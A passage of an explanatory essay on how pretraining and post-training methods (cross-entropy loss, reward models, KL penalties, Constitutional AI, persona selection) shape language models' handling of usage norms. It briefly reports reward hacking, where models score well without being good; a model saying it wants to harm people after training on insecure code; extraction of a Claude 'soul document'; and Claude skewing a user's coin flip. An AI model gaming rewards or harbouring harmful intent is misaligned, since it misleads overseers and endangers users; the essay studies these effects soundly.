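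Bergenholtz and Gouws ask dictionary editors to tell users why a form is missing. Corpus builders could do something similar by publishing how much of each language variety their filters remove. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of the C4 blocklist only because C4's makers had released their scripts, which allowed an outside team to rebuild the corpus without the blocklist. Outsiders can't make that comparison for the corpora behind most commercial models.

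## What next-token prediction learns and misses

Once a text has passed the filters, pretraining treats every token in it as the right answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, call the measure of the model's error the cross-entropy loss. For a single position it comes down to one line:

loss = −ln (probability the model gave to the actual next token)

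A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the corpus.

These losses are in nats, a unit named after the natural logarithm, ln. The loss is one nat when the model assigned the actual token a probability of about 37 per cent, or 1/*e*, where *e* is the base of that logarithm. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The choice of unit does not affect which model has the lowest loss.

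### Why a disapproving prediction costs more

In the invented corpus, casual writers chose *irregardless* in 9 per cent of the places where it competed with *regardless*. Suppose one model predicts exactly that, while another predicts 1 per cent, as if nearly all casual writers obeyed the style guides. To keep the arithmetic simple, both models consider only these two words. Over 100 such places, their losses in nats are:

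| | Model predicting 9% | Model predicting 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At each of the 9 uses of *irregardless* | 2.41 | 4.61 |
| At each of the 91 uses of *regardless* | 0.094 | 0.010 |
| Total | 30.3 | 42.4 |
| Average per place | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The model that gives the nonstandard word too low a probability has a slightly smaller loss wherever the writer chose *regardless*, but a much larger one at the other nine places. Overestimating the word's frequency doesn't help either, since a model that gave it a probability of 20 per cent would have an average loss of 0.35 nats.

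Calculus shows that 9 per cent is the best prediction. If writers use a form in a share *p* of the places and the model predicts it with probability *q*, the average loss is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln (1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)], which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Gibbs' inequality extends the result to a whole vocabulary. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) notes that training on any such rule should recover the true distribution of tokens.

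For a language model, the "true distribution" is the conditional distribution of the corpus, which is how often writers followed a given context with each continuation. In the example, even a perfect predictor would have an average loss of 0.30 nats, because casual writers vary. The other 0.12 nats come from predicting what people ought to have written.

The penalty for giving too little probability to a word that appears in the text has no upper limit. If a model gave *irregardless* zero probability, its loss would be infinite the first time the word appeared. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the loss as a measure of coverage, and the loss is low only if the model covers as much of the reference text as possible. A model that left out *linie*, as the new Danish dictionaries did, would also have infinite loss if the word appeared.

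The next-token objective also doesn't explicitly penalise any word. When a writer chooses *regardless*, training raises the probability of *regardless*, and *irregardless* becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, is common in post-training, and often penalises bad choices explicitly.

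All this describes an ideal case. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on checking robots' actions, gives a short proof that finds the minimum over all possible functions, but a real model has a fixed size and learns from a finite corpus. Rare forms also add very little to the average loss. Suppose a place for either word turns up once in every million tokens of casual text. The disapproving model's average loss over that text would then be only 0.00000012 nats higher, and a model of limited size can reduce its loss far more by improving on common material. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to use its capacity for a variety as scarce in the corpus as African American Language, even before anyone disapproves of it.

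### What context adds

A language model computes a new set of probabilities for every context, and the loss rewards it for telling contexts apart.

In the invented corpus before filtering, *irregardless* filled 10 of 1,000 places, 9 of them among the 100 casual ones and 1 among the 900 edited ones. A model that couldn't distinguish casual from edited text would do best to give the word a probability of 1 per cent everywhere, for an average loss of 0.056 nats. A model that could distinguish them would predict 9 per cent in casual text and about 0.1 per cent in edited text, which would lower the average loss by a third, to 0.038 nats. A prediction of 1 per cent in casual text therefore need not come from disapproval, because a model that is bad at recognising casual writing would make the same prediction.

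Real contexts carry much finer clues, such as the topic, the spelling, the apparent age of the writer and the kind of website. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) argues that language models are therefore always models of particular varieties of language, whether or not their developers think of them that way. It attributes many problems to a mismatch between the variety developers intend to model and the one the corpus represents. A model described as having learned English has learned whichever mixture of Englishes the filters let through.

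Models also learn associations from context that have little to do with grammar. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a sentence begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". If the corpus contains many such sentences, the model may learn to associate professors with male pronouns. This association could predict the next word accurately, but it reflects how people have written about professors, and anyone who uses it to judge how many professors are men will get the wrong number.

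### Rulings are also text

A large web crawl includes writing about language, such as style guides, teachers' corrections, arguments under news articles and dictionary entries for *irregardless*, and the model has to predict all of it. After "There is no such word as", a good predictor gives *irregardless* a fairly high probability. After "The correct form is", in a discussion of the same word, it should favour *regardless*.

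If web text resembles the collections Peters searched, it contains more rulings on this word than uses of it, so a base model trained on it has more evidence about the word's bad reputation than about the people who say it.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay on AI safety, extends the argument from grammar to morals. A promise binds the person who makes it, an accusation calls for a reply, and someone making an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception to it. A model has to capture how these work to predict what comes after them. Millions of posts complaining about taxes show what people judge to be bad and how others respond to the judgment, even though no single post contains moral philosophy. The essay concludes that pretraining already supplies norms and that post-training mostly selects among them.

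The first half of that conclusion is hard to dispute. It applies the better argument against *Webster's Third* to a corpus. But the corpus contains every side of each dispute about usage. Some writers say that *irregardless* is not a word, and others reply that it is. To predict the text, a model must learn which kind of writer says which, but it never has to determine which side is right to lower its loss.

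### Knowing a norm and following it

A model can therefore know a norm, in the sense that it correctly predicts how people state and enforce it, without following it in its own writing. Learning that style guides reject *irregardless* lowers the model's loss on style guides, but if it applies that rule to a casual message, its loss there rises, from 0.30 to 0.42 nats in the example. A well-trained base model should follow a norm about as often as writers do in the same context, which is nearly always in a letter to a bank and less often in a text message.

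A model that predicts plots accurately will write about bad behaviour, because plots need villains. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by ordinary prediction on collections of stories, then had people judge the sentences it produced. After training on science-fiction plots, 27 per cent of the sentences described behaviour that breaks social norms. The figure was 73 per cent for a catalogue of plots for popular fiction, though that sample had only 50 sentences.

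Peng and colleagues also used a classifier built on another pretrained model, BERT. Its first training examples came from a children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. After some adaptation to the two kinds of fiction, the classifier agreed with human judges on 81 to 82 per cent of the generated sentences. So it could learn to recognise the norms, while the model trained to continue stories regularly wrote about people breaking them. The experiment shows that recognising norms and following them are separate abilities that need separate tests, although it doesn't show a single model breaking a norm it can recognise, because it used a different model for each task.

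The same gap can appear within a single model when it comments on language. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) studies gendered language, including which usages models present as correct. A chatbot revising a text might justify its changes by saying that it is incorrect to call a person named Casey "they". The paper also warns that a model may not follow the principles it states, and so may unexpectedly produce wording that excludes people. Asking a model about a usage is therefore a poor way to find out what it will write.

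The Cosmos essay considers this objection, comparing the model to an actor who can play a saint as well as a villain without being a saint. It replies that a model trained on the whole range of human judgment has learned the structure that post-training needs, and that its most likely output, without steering, already reflects human norms. That seems plausible for most text, since most people usually follow most norms. But if so, the model behaves well only because it predicts that the writers it imitates would, and it will behave badly wherever they would.

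The essay also says that it would count against its view if base models' tendency toward human behaviour did not change with the framing of the prompt. Checking for that change would be a good test of whether a model knows norms, but it can't show that the model is guided by them, because the actor would pass too.

### From predicting words to using them

So far the model has only produced probabilities, which makes it much like a descriptive dictionary. Anyone who can see the probabilities can give the model a casual sentence, find that *irregardless* gets 9 per cent, and learn something about usage without the model having used the word.

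To write text, a base model picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats. The resulting text shows the chosen tokens but not their probabilities. The model will add a warning to a slur only if the text so far resembles text that contains warnings. If it resembles a thread of insults, the likely continuation is another insult. A base model can't record such language from a distance, as Trench's historian could, because everything it writes is a continuation of the text.

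How often a word appears also depends on how the program picks each token. Developers usually set a "temperature", which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each word as often as the model predicts. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The squares of 0.09 and 0.91 are 0.0081 and 0.8281, so *irregardless* comes up about 1 time in 100 instead of 9 in 100. As the temperature approaches 0, so does the word's probability.

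A temperature of 0.5 thus gives the same 1 per cent as the disapproving model, though nobody has disapproved of the rarer form. Bergenholtz and Gouws remarked that advising people to write as the majority writes turns a description into a prescription. A low temperature has the same effect automatically, at every word, and the user usually sees only the majority form.

In training, a language model always predicts the next token of something a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites earlier work that found that the spread of a model's predictions started at about the right level and grew as the text got longer. A model can therefore predict people's text accurately and still write text that isn't representative of theirs.

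### Do samples lean toward an ideal?

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that pretraining only describes human language. It proposes that when many answers would do, the one a model picks combines a "descriptive" component, what is statistically normal, with a "prescriptive" component, what is ideal.

The first experiment used an invented hobby called glubbing. GPT-4 received a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, with an average of about 45, and a grade for each person. It then had to pick a sample number. The samples averaged 46.7 when long hours earned the best grades, 36.5 when short hours did, and 44.95 when hours in the middle of the range did. The model could report the true average in every case, so it had not misread the data. Random grades produced no significant shift. The prompts also described glubbing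 as healthy in one version and risky in another, so the grades were not the only sign of what was ideal.

In the main test, Sivaprasad and colleagues asked 15 models about 500 real concepts, such as daily hours of television. For each concept, they asked for the average, the ideal and, in a separate prompt, a number, without specifying average or ideal. They then counted how often this last answer fell on the ideal side of the average, which should happen half the time by chance. GPT-4's answer did so for 304 (68 per cent) of the 444 concepts that gave a usable comparison.

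GPT-4 has been through post-training, which could explain the result. The study also included five pairs of Llama models, openly released by Meta, each pair consisting of a base model and its post-trained version:

| Llama version and size (parameters) | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 billion | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| 2, 13 billion | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| 2, 70 billion | 62.2% | 68.8% |
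| 3, 8 billion | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| 3, 70 billion | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Four of the five base models leaned toward the ideal by a statistically significant margin, and the smallest model narrowly missed significance. Post-training increased the lean in every pair. On average, the base models were 12 percentage points above chance and the post-trained models were 19 points above, so by this crude measure roughly two-thirds of the lean was present before post-training. Sivaprasad and colleagues also write that the lean seems to come from pretraining, although they list its origin among the questions that need more work.

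The measurement has a weakness because it records only which side of the average a sample falls on. Sivaprasad and colleagues repeated the exercise on 40 everyday quantities from an earlier study of people, with GPT-4's random variation switched off. Every sample was between 2 and 4, and 30 of the 40 were exactly 3. For calories eaten in a day, the model gave an average of 2,500, an ideal of 2,000 and a sample of 4. That sample counts as leaning toward the ideal because both are below the average, but it looks much more like a default small number than a value judgment. The test on 500 concepts has the same weakness, and it is unclear how much this affects its results.

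Bad sampling may also partly explain a gap between the average a post-trained model reports and the number it picks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models fail at drawing single samples even when they can state the distribution correctly, and attributes the failure to post-training.

The medical test in the study is less open to this objection because its answers are sensible numbers. GPT-4, playing a doctor, estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms, and 26 of the estimates fell on the ideal side of the average it gave. Many of the differences were half a week or less, but a hospital planning its beds around the estimates would still want the average.

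If base models do lean toward the ideal, this need not contradict the mathematics of cross-entropy. People who write about television often write about how much of it one should watch, so the text itself may lean that way. Participants in the earlier study showed the same lean. They put average viewing at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal at 1.63, and gave 2.87 when asked simply for a number. A model that predicted such people perfectly would give the same answers, accurately describing what people say about television but not how much they watch.

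The base models may also have learned from other models' output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that this can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama, and Olmo 3's training data openly includes instructions with model answers before post-training begins. Some of the lean could have come from that data. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare a base model's samples with how its own training text continues in the same contexts, which is possible with an open corpus. Sivaprasad and colleagues instead compared the samples with averages that the models reported. Their results are evidence that pretraining doesn't record the world neutrally, but they don't show whether it records text accurately.

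### What the text does not record

The corpus lacks some of what lexicographers care about. Murray's physicists pronounced *gaseous* in six ways but presumably spelled it in one, so written text preserves none of that variation. Most ordinary conversation is never written down, so a web crawl will miss what miners say to each other underground, as Johnson's books did. A text message can look like speech, but its writer chose the spelling and had time to delete.

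Next-token prediction also misses a writer's intention, except where it affects the rest of the text. A sentence containing *irregardless*, for example, could be a mistake or a joke. Training rewards a model for recognising the joke only if doing so helps it predict later text, such as a reply of "lol".

Frequencies alone also can't separate what is common from what people approve of. A continuation may have a low probability because few people need the word, because polite people avoid it, or because the point is too obvious to write down. A model can easily learn the reason for *irregardless*, since many people have written down what they think of it, but most habits of usage attract no comment. Someone who writes "The professor said that he" may be talking about a particular man, may believe that professors are men, or may never have thought about it, and the model learns the same pronoun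 in each case. A developer who wants the model to write "they" instead has to teach it that some other way.

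## How post-training applies norms

Developers have several ways to teach a model to write "they", and most use more than one. OpenAI set the pattern for combining methods in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, estimates that InstructGPT was trained on about 10,000 example answers and 100,000 comparisons between answers. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that he worked on, used about a million of each.

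### Example answers

Lambert shows how training on example answers changes a model's output. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a Llama base model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, built on the same base model, wrote a full sentence about Bush and a second giving his dates in office.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the model still learns to match the frequencies in its training text. But that text is now a small collection that developers wrote or approved, and they set the norm by choosing what it includes. If every example letter contains *regardless*, the model learns to write *regardless* in letters. The examples don't show whether their writers rejected *irregardless* or never thought of it.

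Developers also edit the wording of the training text. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert mentions pipelines that remove common phrases such as "Certainly". This prescribes usage by omission, as with *linie*, except that the base model was already trained on many examples of the omitted word.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Comparisons include a rejected answer, which the examples lack. In one of Lambert's illustrations, the request is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer begins with the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other says that people built a special rocket. Both are true and in good English, so a rater who picks the second is judging what suits a child.

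The reward model turns such choices into scores. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers the higher one:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. When one answer scores one unit higher, the model predicts that 73 per cent of raters will choose that answer. If a letter with *regardless* scores two units above the same letter with *irregardless*, the prediction rises to 88 per cent for the first letter. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

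Up to this point, the reward model only describes its raters' preferences. It resembles the panel of writers that *The American Heritage Dictionary* consulted. A dictionary could print how such a panel split, but an assistant has to choose a word.

In the last step, training makes the assistant's high-scoring answers more likely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that if training only maximises the score, a near tie among raters can become a rule without exceptions. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, the first gets a slightly higher score, and the assistant maximises its average score by giving that answer every time.

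### The penalty for moving away

To restrain this, developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the model as it was before the step began. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model only approximates people's judgment, so an assistant trained too hard to raise the reward model's scores can learn to give answers that score well without being good.

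In the running example, a base model writes *irregardless* in 9 per cent of the places where casual writers choose between the two words. Give *irregardless* a reward of 0 and *regardless* a reward of 2, and set β to 1:

| Share of *irregardless* | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (no change) | 1.820 | 0 | 1.820 |
| 1.3% | 1.974 | 0.055 | 1.919 |
| 0% | 2.000 | 0.094 | 1.906 |

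Dropping the word altogether earns the highest reward, but the last 1.3 per cent costs more in penalty than it brings in.

The best share follows from a short argument. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The move gains the difference in reward and pays the difference in penalty. At the optimum no such move can help, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

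reward − β × ln(new probability / base probability)

Solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with calculus, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other distribution does as well.

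The base odds of *irregardless* against *regardless* are 9 to 91, or 0.099. Giving *irregardless* a reward two units lower multiplies those odds by exp(−2/β). At β = 1 this factor is 0.135, and the word's share falls from 9 per cent to 1.3 per cent. At β = 0.5 it is 0.018, and the share falls to 0.18 per cent. A stronger penalty for departing from the base model, β = 2, would leave the share at 3.5 per cent.

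Some papers, including *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it. In their notation, a larger β means a stronger push away from the base model, and β = 2 is equivalent to β = 0.5 here.

### What the formula implies for usage

Under the formula, any form the base model could write keeps some probability, however small, so post-training doesn't ban forms completely, as a blocklist does or as the Danish Council did when it withdrew *linie*. It isn't quite recommendation either, because the user sees the chosen word but not the alternatives or the reason for the choice.

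The formula also applies to each request separately. A reward model could mark down *irregardless* in a letter to a bank and still favour it in an answer to a question about disputed words. This would preserve the distinction between using a word and mentioning it, but it depends on the raters. If they mark down every answer that contains a slur, the assistant will also learn to avoid explaining the slur.

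Post-training doesn't change the balance between two usages when raters have no preference. If they don't care whether an answer says *gray* or *grey*, both spellings get the same reward and keep the ratio they had in the base model. American spelling would then remain the assistant's default because it dominated the corpus, even though nobody in post-training favoured it.

Combining the base model with the raters' preferences also produces a result that matches neither. In the example, casual writers use *irregardless* 9 per cent of the time, and with a reward gap of two, 12 per cent of raters prefer it. The trained model at β = 1 writes it 1.3 per cent of the time, because the formula multiplies one minority share by the other. Xiao and colleagues consider this a bias and propose a different penalty that would make the model reproduce the raters' 12 per cent.

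Whether that is an improvement depends on what the ratings are for. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one, where the owner needs to know how preferences are split. Somebody who asks for a letter to a bank presumably wants the better word every time. Using the other word 12 per cent of the time would represent the raters accurately, but about one person in eight would get the worse word.

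### Why practice departs from the formula

Researchers often report that assistants lose variety in this step. The formula predicts some of that loss. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. A 51 to 49 split among raters amounts to a reward gap of only 0.04. If the base model found both answers equally likely, then at β = 0.01 the trained model would give the first one 98 per cent of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues mention settings as low as 0.001, at which the model would effectively always give the first answer.

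Raters' preference for familiar text adds to this. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to judge an answer more helpful if it was more typical, meaning that a base model gave it a higher probability. The reward therefore partly reflects the base probability, which is already a factor in the formula. This raises the base probability to the power 1 + α/β, where α measures the preference for typical text. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

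If the lower figure held for single words, *irregardless* would fall from 9 to 2.6 per cent at β = 1, even if the raters had no opinion of it. The study measured whole answers on one rating scale, so the 2.6 per cent is only an illustration. But the mechanism works without a rule against the word, much like the low temperature in the previous section.

Other losses are real departures from the formula, which gives the best of all conceivable distributions. A model of limited size may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman illustrates the consequence with a toy case in which an automatic check awards 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Three of the five possible answers are valid, and the ideal result would keep all three in their old proportions. Suppose the model can reach only two other distributions. One nearly keeps those proportions and gives a valid answer 93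 per cent of the time, while the other gives a valid answer 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single answer. By his figures, training favours the lopsided distribution once β falls below about 0.06, because the five extra percentage points of validity then outweigh the penalty.

The penalty averages over what the new model writes, so a form that the new model has stopped writing hardly affects it. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this as penalizing answers that were unlikely under the old model without penalizing the loss of valid ones. The pretraining loss has the opposite asymmetry and penalizes omissions most.

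Raising β is the obvious remedy, and it sometimes works. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β on a small model and compared them with training the model again on correct solutions it had found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, a β of 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for the other method, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematics task, it solved 21 per cent within eight attempts, against 82 per cent for the other method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers the explanation that staying close to the base model helps if that model is already capable and gets in the way if it is weak. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether for training on long chains of reasoning.

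A two-word example also doesn't show that training rewards whole answers. When Xiao and colleagues took random pairs of answers from Llama 2, the old model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this happens because the answers differ in length, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. In such a pair, the raters' view of a single word may make almost no difference.

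### Ratings as a survey and as a rule

The meaning of a rating depends on what developers asked raters to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) borrow terms from linguistics to distinguish two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, so disagreement among them can be informative. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one belief set out in written guidelines, so disagreement means that someone made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap.

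They divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20 and had every group judge the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
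| Control | the same as for guidelines | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement in the first group was 73.9 per cent, but the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent.

The control group is the most interesting for post-training. Its question sounded like a request to apply a rule, but the group was given only a short definition, which was not enough to provide a shared standard. Its members agreed as little as the annotators whom Röttger and colleagues had asked for personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about.

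Ratings collected this way record what raters prefer, but the rest of post-training turns those preferences into a rule, even if no one in the process has decided that a usage is wrong. Suppose 20 people see two versions of a text message, without guidelines, and 12 prefer the one without *irregardless*. The reward model then scores that version 0.41 higher, and at β = 0.1 the optimisation cuts the word's frequency from 9 per cent to 0.17 per cent for every user, including those who would have preferred the version with it.

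Röttger and colleagues call data "an undesirable middle ground" when it neither preserves the range of opinion nor applies one belief consistently. They also cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to judge African American English toxic. That finding is useful as a survey result, but a reward model trained on such ratings penalizes African American English.

Written guidelines at least let outsiders read the rule and dispute it. They take a lot of work to write and never cover every case, so some personal judgment remains. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied the same standard, but it doesn't measure the quality of that standard, which depends partly on who wrote it. The experiment was also small and used yes-or-no labels, while most reward models learn from comparisons. Its main lesson should still carry over to comparisons, because raters without a rule can only give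 their own opinions.

### Written principles with a model as judge

A model can also do the rating. In December 2022, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a method called Constitutional AI. It starts from a list of principles, some phrased as questions such as "Is the answer truthful?" The model writes an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and revises it. A model also compares pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replace human ones in training. Lambert traces the method's development up to 2026.

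By 2024, Anthropic was using a variant to shape Claude's character. As Anthropic's Amanda Askell described it, the model writes requests relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. The process uses no human ratings. The list later grew into long prose. In late 2025, a researcher extracted passages of what people called a "soul document" from a Claude model, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models on the text. The company published a long constitution in January 2026.

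OpenAI's Model Spec has a different role from the early constitution, at least in principle. Lambert explains that the constitution was used in training, with no promise about how the finished model would behave, while the Model Spec states the intended behaviour. Users can therefore compare an answer with the Model Spec and see where it deviates. Bergenholtz and Gouws asked dictionary editors for the same openness. However, publishing the document doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and Lambert notes that outsiders can't see how much effort a company puts into making it do so.

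A constitution might include a principle favoring clear, professional writing, but it is unlikely to mention *irregardless*. The judging model has to infer that the word doesn't belong in a letter to a bank. It can do so because its pretraining data included style guides, so applying the norm depends on what the model learned in a stage that was supposed only to describe language.

### What the judge inherits

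Reward models trained on human comparisons have the same dependence, because developers usually build them from an existing language model. They replace the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a score, then continue training on comparisons.

Christian and colleagues tested what reward models retain from the language models they are built on. They had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

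The pattern held across 54 versions of the questions. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized and relative. Even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten favourites, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had 5 relationship words and no achievement words.

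The base models showed the same contrast in their token probabilities before any post-training. To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons or more largely removed it. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many comparisons.

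One-word answers about the greatest thing ever differ greatly from ordinary use, and the study tracked only two kinds of value through training. Stronger training may also override more of the base model's influence than the training in these comparisons did. Lambert reports that in his own experiment, different base models trained towards the same written character ended up with similar personas. Still, reward models trained on identical ratings differed, which rules out the idea that a reward model contains only its raters' opinions.

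The base model therefore influences the outcome twice, once as the starting probability in the formula and once through the reward. A reward model that has already learned the reputation of *irregardless* in pretraining may need very few ratings to score the word lower. If web text doesn't discuss a usage, or is wrong about it, the reward model has to learn the norm entirely from the ratings.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at each stage of its training. It calls a bias deep if the model still favors the same answer when the question takes another form, and shallow if that preference disappears. Most of the deep biases were already present after pretraining, while the shallow ones kept growing through every later stage. This is consistent with post-training changing how a model replies to familiar kinds of request more than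 what it has already learned.

### One character from many

Post-training can be described as changing the odds of particular answers, but researchers at Anthropic describe it as choosing a speaker. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe that a base model has to predict speeches, novels and forum quarrels, and can do this well only by modelling the people who produce them. It can therefore continue a text in the manner of very many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, which the researchers call the Assistant. They say the idea is older, and that they have named it and tested it against the evidence.

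On this view, every training example is evidence about the Assistant. The model in effect learns what sort of character would give that answer, and becomes more like that character in general. This explains why training a model to insert security flaws into code when users haven't asked for them can lead it to say it wants to harm people. Similarly, training it to use archaic names for birds can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did for a time in the nineteenth century. A lexicographer would recognise the second case, since readers can infer something about a person from that person's use of dated words.

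The framing of an example changes what it shows about the writer, as it does when a dictionary lists a slur. Training on insecure code doesn't lead to broader bad behaviour if the user in the training text explicitly asks for that code, because writing it is then a sign of following instructions.

A small calculation shows how this could affect *irregardless*. Suppose the base model assigns equal probability to a message coming from a casual writer, who uses the word 17.9 per cent of the time, and a careful one, who uses it 0.1 per cent of the time. The two rates average to the familiar 9 per cent. The model is then given ten example replies with *regardless* and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each writer's weight by how likely that writer would be to produce the examples. The careful writer's share rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and the rate of *irregardless* falls to 2.3 per cent.

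The reweighting formula could produce the same 2.3 per cent with a suitable reward. But the careful writer also has other habits, perhaps using *whom* and putting full stops in text messages, and the model will adopt more of those too, although no training example required them. The formula doesn't explain this spread, because it treats each request separately and doesn't specify how training on one affects the rest. The persona account explains the spread but doesn't predict how much a given reward will change the probability of a given word.

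The two accounts are compatible. Both describe post-training as multiplying the base model's probabilities by a factor, which one account applies to answers and the other to the imagined people who might write them.

Studies of models' internal states give the persona account some support. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that post-trained models largely reuse the internal patterns that represent characters in the base model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotion in the internal states of base models as accurately as in their post-trained versions, so post-training had not created these representations of emotion.

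People still disagree about how much of an assistant's behaviour the chosen character explains. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on advanced AI, argues that the theory is incomplete and will remain so. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure, and expect that much more post-training could teach models to behave in ways that no character in the corpus would.

They also report a result that would not be expected from a simple choice of character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. The model only had to continue the user's message. It wrote "heads", which led to the puzzle, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model typically split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had affected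 text that was supposed to be the user's. If habits of wording spread in the same way, asking an assistant to continue another person's casual message may not bring back the 9 per cent.

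## What post-training loses

The coin test suggests that post-training can change what a model predicts about people, as well as how it writes in its own role. Three experiments from 2026 measured such changes on a much larger scale. Two compared how well base and post-trained models predict what people do, and the third compared the models' prose with human writing.

### Predicting people's moves in games

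*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict the decisions people make in games of several rounds. It tested 120 pairs of openly released models, with both models in each pair from the same developer, on 10,050 human decisions.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer twenty times, and the buyer has to decide how far to trust the description. In the negotiation game, players haggle over a single item and can leave to deal with someone else. The other decisions came from ten-round versions of two classic "matrix games". One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other,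 although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

Shapira and colleagues used the models to predict people's decisions, not to play. For every decision, they gave a model the rules and the transcript so far, then read off the probabilities of the decision words, such as "accept" and "reject". They checked how closely these probabilities correlated with people's choices, and tallied which model of each pair did better. They left out comparisons in which neither model predicted well, or in which either gave the decision words too little probability.

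They added two simpler tests to see where the result would stop holding. One used 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and the other used 1,001 choices between two lotteries.
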